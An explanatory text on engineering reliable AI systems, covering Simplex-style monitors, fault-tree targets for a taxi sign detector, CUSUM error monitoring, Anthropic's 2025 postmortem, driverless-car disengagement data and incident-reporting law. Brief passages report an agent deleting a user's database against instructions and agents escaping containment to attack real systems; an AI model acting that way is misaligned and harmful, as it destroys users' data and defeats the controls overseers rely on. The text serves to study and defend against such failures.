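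A model is an especially poor check on errors it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because they marked wrong answers as right when they shared the mistake. A check that works differently is better, such as running the code or looking up a cited court case in a legal database.

### A simple monitor that can take over

Voting gives every channel equal weight. The *Simplex* design, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s, instead pairs a complex controller with a much simpler backup. The complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor switches control to the backup whenever the system is about to leave the range of conditions in which the backup can keep it safe. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the backup, which is useful when the complex controller is a neural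 network that nobody can verify.

For example, suppose a neural network drives a car, and the backup simply brakes. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $a$, the car needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², that is 43.3 metres. But if the monitor checks the distance to a stationary obstacle only ten times a second, the network might accelerate between checks. At 3 m/s², the car would travel another 2 metres and then need 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake when the gap falls to 46.5 metres, whatever the network is doing.

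This protection works only if the monitor measures the gap correctly. If the monitor uses the same camera and object detector as the network, both fail when the detector misses an obstacle. A radar would be less likely to fail at the same time as the camera system.

The design also requires a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs calculate the same outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, because the crew can fly and land safely without it. In a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was right. However, an aircraft that loses all its flight controls, as Flight 232 did, has no safe state to switch to. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may also be unsafe, so a monitor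 that brakes too readily creates its own danger.

### What can a software agent fall back on?

A software agent can usually stop without causing harm, provided it hasn't left a task half finished. If it has already made a harmful change, the best fallback is to undo it. A system can save a copy of a database before every change and restore it on request, without judging whether the change was sensible. After the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data, he got it back because the database could be restored. But a system can't undo a payment that a bank has carried out or the leak of a password, so it has to prevent harmful actions of this kind.

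The most reliable way for a system to tolerate a failing agent is to limit the agent's permissions. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its access like that of an untrusted account. They stress that separate software must enforce these limits, and that the agent must not be able to override it. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters relied on the agent to obey them, whereas a database account without permission to delete records would have blocked the command.

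Even separate software can have vulnerabilities. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents escaped their containment and affected real systems, although the usual safeguards had been reduced or switched off. The software that enforces the limits therefore has to withstand an agent that searches for ways around them.

A person should confirm any irreversible actions that an agent's job requires. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which can't be undone. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all of them would take more than eight hours, while reviewing those 10 would take five minutes. The reviewer would also be more likely to read 10 requests carefully than 1,000, for the same reason that inspectors who rarely find cracks become less vigilant. A second agent running on the same model is a poor substitute for the person, because such agents often fail together,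 according to Pan and colleagues.

### How good does the learned part have to be?

Engineers can also work backwards from a system's safety target to calculate how often a learned part can be allowed to fail. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera films the view ahead as the aircraft taxis, and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. The system can warn the pilots or apply the brakes, but Pai's calculation covers only the warning.

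It starts with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. Here the event is a missing or false warning, which could result from a failure of the sign detector, the controller, the cockpit display or other hardware. Any one of these failures is enough to cause the event, so their probabilities roughly add up. The effects are slight because the pilots are also watching for signs, so aviation guidance allows such a failure once in 1,000 flight hours. After part of that allowance is assigned to the other components, the detector may miss a sign in no more than 1 in 5,000 taxi operations.

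The network processes 12 images before it is too late to stop, and the system issues a warning if it finds the sign in at least 6. The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{no warning}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the system misses about 1 sign in 20,000, which is within the target, and it still just meets the target at $p = 0.124$. A network that gets one image in ten wrong would therefore be good enough, and Pai sets the requirement at that level.

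Requiring six detections instead of one also limits false alarms. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images, again independently. If one detection were enough, 46% of 12-image sequences would cause a false alarm. If six were required, about 1 in 90,000 would. Pai leaves false alarms to future work.

All these results depend on the assumption that misses in successive images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false. The images show the same sign in the same light, a fraction of a second apart. Pai uses the assumption only to set the requirements and says engineers must test the finished system on real sequences. But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction".

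That argument is weak for the per-image requirement. Suppose low sun hides the sign in all 12 images on 1% of approaches. The network could still miss fewer than 10% of images overall, but the system would miss at least 1% of signs, 50 times the rate it is allowed. Voting can't help when every image fails, so such approaches would have to be rarer than 1 in 5,000, which is as strict as the target for the whole detector.

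Developers also have to count images when they test the network and approaches to signs when they test the whole detector. Pai calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent images to check the network's error rate closely enough. By the rule of three, checking the detector's target directly requires 15,000 separate approaches without a missed warning. Twelve images from the same approach count as only one approach.

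Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods also applies to fault trees, which in aviation normally include only hardware failures. Pai gives much the same answer as Zhao, that it is uncertain which inputs will arrive. Even so, a fault tree can give a badly wrong result if it omits a shared cause of the failures.

### What safety standards accept

Like IEC 61508, aviation guidelines for conventional software rely on stricter development methods rather than measured failure rates. For learned components, Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets as well. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes linking safety targets to a model's measured performance, but Pai points out that the paper doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE were still writing their guidance on machine learning when Pai's paper appeared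 in 2025.

Standards for road vehicles deal more directly with this kind of failure. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles specifically. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard exists.

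The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predates most modern machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Developers can verify a conventional guard with established methods, as in the Simplex design, but they still have to show that it can detect the danger and that a safe fallback exists.

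## What can be monitored once the system is in use?

The requests a system receives, the correct answers and the software can all change after the tests done before release, so operators also have to measure the system while people are using it. They can monitor its inputs, outputs and outcomes, but the measurements available soonest are usually the weakest evidence of failure.

Operators can monitor inputs immediately, along with most facts about outputs, such as how often the system declines to answer, how often staff override it and how often its tools return errors. For agents, Pan and colleagues add unusual sequences of tool calls and contradictions in the agent's memory. These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous. For example, a rise in overrides could mean that answers have got worse or that staff have become stricter.

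Outcomes show directly whether the system was right, but they often arrive late. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The operator of a chatbot may never find out, because a customer who gets a wrong answer may not notice. Operators can shorten the wait by paying people to mark a random sample of answers. They can also rerun *sentinel cases*, a fixed set of questions with known answers, which can reveal a change in the system within hours but not a change in what users ask.

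### Inputs can change without harm, and harm can come without a change in inputs

A *drift test* compares recent inputs with earlier ones. Suppose 10% of the questions to a support chatbot were about refunds during testing, and this week the figure is 13% (260 of 2,000 questions). If the underlying share were still 10%, chance would typically move the weekly figure by about 0.7 percentage points. The 3-point rise is more than four times that, so the mix of questions has almost certainly changed. For free text, the software first converts each request into a list of numbers, then compares the recent lists with the earlier ones.

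A change in the share of questions about refunds is harmless if the chatbot handles them as well as it handles the rest. Large samples also make drift tests sensitive to trivial changes. With a million questions, a rise in that share from 10% to 10.1% would set off the same alarm.

The reverse case, where the right answers change but the inputs don't, is more dangerous. Researchers call it *concept drift*. When the airline in the earlier example revises its bereavement fares, customers keep asking the same questions in the same words, and the chatbot's old answers become wrong. No test of the inputs can detect this. An input alarm is a good reason to mark more answers, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the answers are still right.

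### Detecting an error rate that doubles

Suppose staff mark a random sample of answers, the error rate has long been 1%, and the operator wants to know quickly if it rises to 2%. An ordinary statistical test run every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would give at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that allow for repeated decisions.

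One such rule is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, test. It keeps a running total that rises with each error and falls with each correct answer. An error is twice as likely at a 2% error rate as at 1%, while a correct answer is very slightly less likely. The logarithms of these two ratios are

$$\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} = 0.693, \qquad \ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} = -0.01015.$$

Dividing both by 0.01015 gives more convenient scores of about +68 for an error and −1 for a correct answer. If $w_n$ is the score of answer $n$, the total is

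$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + w_n),$$

and the alarm goes off when it reaches a chosen threshold. At a 1% error rate, the total falls by an average of 0.31 per answer and keeps returning to zero. At 2%, it climbs by an average of 0.38.

The table gives approximate results for three thresholds, assuming that errors are independent and the total starts from zero.

| Threshold | Answers between false alarms (1% errors) | Answers until the alarm (2% errors) |
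|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,100 | 350 |
| 400 | 23,000 | 850 |
| 600 | 190,000 | 1,400 |

If staff mark 100 answers a day, the lowest threshold detects a doubling of the error rate in three or four days but gives a false alarm about every three weeks. The highest threshold gives a false alarm about once in five years but takes two weeks to detect a doubling. If the service handles 100,000 requests a day, it would give 28,000 wrong answers in those two weeks, half of them because of the increase.

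Smaller changes are much harder to detect. At an error rate of 1.2%, the total still falls on average, so the test would raise an alarm little sooner than if nothing had changed. Bursts of errors, such as when many customers ask about the same confusing bill, can also set off the alarm without any lasting change.

Unlike an inspection for cracks, the test also relies on failures that have already happened. At the middle threshold, staff will on average have marked about 17 wrong answers before the alarm sounds. That may be acceptable for a support chatbot, but not for an agent that can delete a database. For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend examining each action before it takes effect. Fixed rules can block forbidden actions, and a second monitor can look for actions that seem ordinary individually but don't fit the task as a sequence. The response should range from extra logging to isolating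 the system, depending on the severity of the risk.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, and denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand.

The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, the service sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first, this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the service spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent far more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

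The harm was uneven because once one of a user's requests had reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing wrong.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

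The remaining fault was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but a workaround for another problem had been hiding this. Engineers had added the workaround after noticing in December 2024 that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025, the engineers deployed what they believed was a proper fix for that problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the shortcut.

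That fault looked random even to the engineers. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. But the fault was systematic, and replacing the shortcut with an exact calculation removed it.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It admits that these tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hides the damage. A benchmark can easily miss a misrouting fault. As a rough example, if misrouting affects 0.8% of requests and lowers accuracy on them by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy drops by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

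The user reports were confusing too, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Continued complaints had, by the end of the month, prompted the investigation that found all three faults.

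In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) quotes an early notice that listed two resolved faults, one of which had affected Sonnet 4 for almost a month. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until mid-September. It removed the faulty TPU setting on 2 September and withdrew the new token-selection code in stages from 4 September. It also added a check for unexpected characters, developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

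Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that caused similar problems in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and told the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from that last instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. As in 2025, internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and user reports helped engineers find the causes.

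These were changes to the software around the models. Users couldn't see most of them, so the models seemed to fail even though nothing had changed. Engineers could correct each change once they had found it.

### The engineer's loop of analysis, repair and retesting

Pan and colleagues adapt a cycle that reliability engineers use for machines. It starts before release with *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail, the likely causes, the signs that would reveal each failure and the controls that could limit it. The table shows four simplified entries from their list.

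| Failure | Possible cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | New users, sensors or policies | More errors on sentinel cases | Targeted retesting |
| Overconfidence | Poor estimates of uncertainty | Wrong answers with high confidence | Recalibrate, or refer cases to a person |
| Tool failure | Timeout or changed data format | Sudden rise in tool errors | Automatic cut-off |
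| Unsafe action | Excessive permissions | Attempted destructive command | Block, confirm or undo |

Such a list covers only the failures someone thinks of. An engineer could have listed "request reaches the wrong server" in advance, but is unlikely to have foreseen that removing an old workaround would expose a fault in how a compiler handles a shortcut.

Once the AI system is in use, a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* handles failures that the list missed. Staff record each failure with its severity and the exact version of the model, documents, tools and permissions involved. Engineers find and correct the cause, then retest the parts that the correction could affect. They also compare the failure rate before and after the correction, since it may not work or may cause new failures.

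Pan and colleagues also want engineers to evaluate the monitoring itself by tracking the severe actions it misses, the time it takes to detect and contain a failure, and the burden of false alarms. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much their recommended controls improve the reliability of deployed agents.

Comparing a system before and after a repair requires more than a count of failures. Anthropic's account, for example, gives the share of requests that the routing fault affected but not the share of answers that were wrong, so an outsider can't calculate how much the failure rate rose.

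### Driverless-car disengagements

A count of incidents can mislead unless it is divided by the amount of use, which engineers call *exposure*. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 150 while use grows from one billion requests to three billion, the rate has fallen by half. Exposure could be measured in miles driven for cars, and Pan and colleagues suggest hours of work or the number of tool calls for agents.

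Their worked example uses historical records of *disengagements*, occasions when a test car in California left autonomous mode. The data cover 479 events from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company, Pan and colleagues fitted the model

$$\text{expected events in month } t = \text{miles in month } t \times e^{\alpha + \beta t},$$

where $\beta$ is the monthly trend in the rate per mile. A negative trend means that disengagements became rarer.

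| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Trend $\beta$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had nearly four times as many events as Zoox, but Zoox had about seven times as many per mile.

Waymo's trend of −0.021 would amount to a fall of about 40% over two years. An ordinary Poisson model gives it a standard error of 0.011, so the trend is 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. But the model assumes that the variance of the monthly count equals its mean. Waymo's variance was about twice its mean, perhaps because bad weather or a particular software version caused events to cluster. Allowing for this multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2.03}$, to 0.016. The trend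 is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and the data are consistent with anything from a 72% fall over the two years to a 28% rise.

Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's records from this period justified more monitoring but not a claim of progress. The trends for Cruise and Pony AI remained clearly negative after the same correction.

Disengagements are an imperfect measure of reliability, even when their trend is clear. A safety driver may take over when the car would have coped, or fail to take over when it is behaving dangerously. The rate can also fall because a company moves its tests to easier roads. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

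### What an update does to earlier evidence

Every number in this kind of analysis applies to a particular version of a system. Zhao defines an AI service's version to include the model's parameters, the standing instructions it receives, the retrieved documents, the filters and the routing between servers. By that definition, Anthropic's change of 29 August created a new version of the service, although no model had changed.

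Changes outside the service invalidate different parts of the evidence. If the mix of users changes, the results for each kind of request may still hold, but the overall failure rate doesn't. If a different person or model marks the answers, the measured failure rate can change even if the service doesn't. Zhao therefore recommends recording the version of the marking method separately.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a company can gather about rare failures. Suppose it checks 100 answers a day and updates its service every two weeks, so it collects 1,400 results per version. Even if none of them are failures, the rule of three only shows that the failure rate is below about 0.2%, and the company has to start counting again after each update.

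Discarding all evidence from earlier versions each time may be too strict. Zhao notes that software engineers have methods for carrying some evidence from one version to the next. These methods require some reason to think the new version is no worse, but Anthropic's engineers had believed their token-selection code was an improvement. As a compromise, Zhao suggests light monitoring at all times and a fuller set of tests after any major change.

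### Which incidents must companies report?

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

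The law covers very few of the failures that concern an ordinary user. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a high threshold, generally deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has become real. An invented court quotation or a month of degraded answers would almost certainly fall below it. Campaigners want a lower threshold that would include the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state published recommendations to expand reporting in November, but these are proposals.

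SB 53 has also produced no public statistics yet. In 2027 the state will begin publishing annual summaries that combine incidents and omit company names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). These totals won't give a failure rate without data on how much the systems are used.

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission originally expected this duty to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, kept the Act's general start date except for provisions with their own dates, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But the amending law also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so it is unclear how much reporting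 Article 73 will produce before then.

Driverless cars are the exception, because the law requires companies to report failures and exposure. Federal rules require crash reports, and companies filed 927 in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). On 28 April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with a broader set of measures. These include system failures that require a human to take over, sudden braking during tests, and *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it.

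Companies must also report the miles they drive in testing and in commercial service, which had been exempt from disengagement reports. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reports and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly ones. Researchers can use these records to calculate rates such as immobilizations per million miles, but not to extend Waymo's trend from 2017 to 2019, because the new reports count different events.
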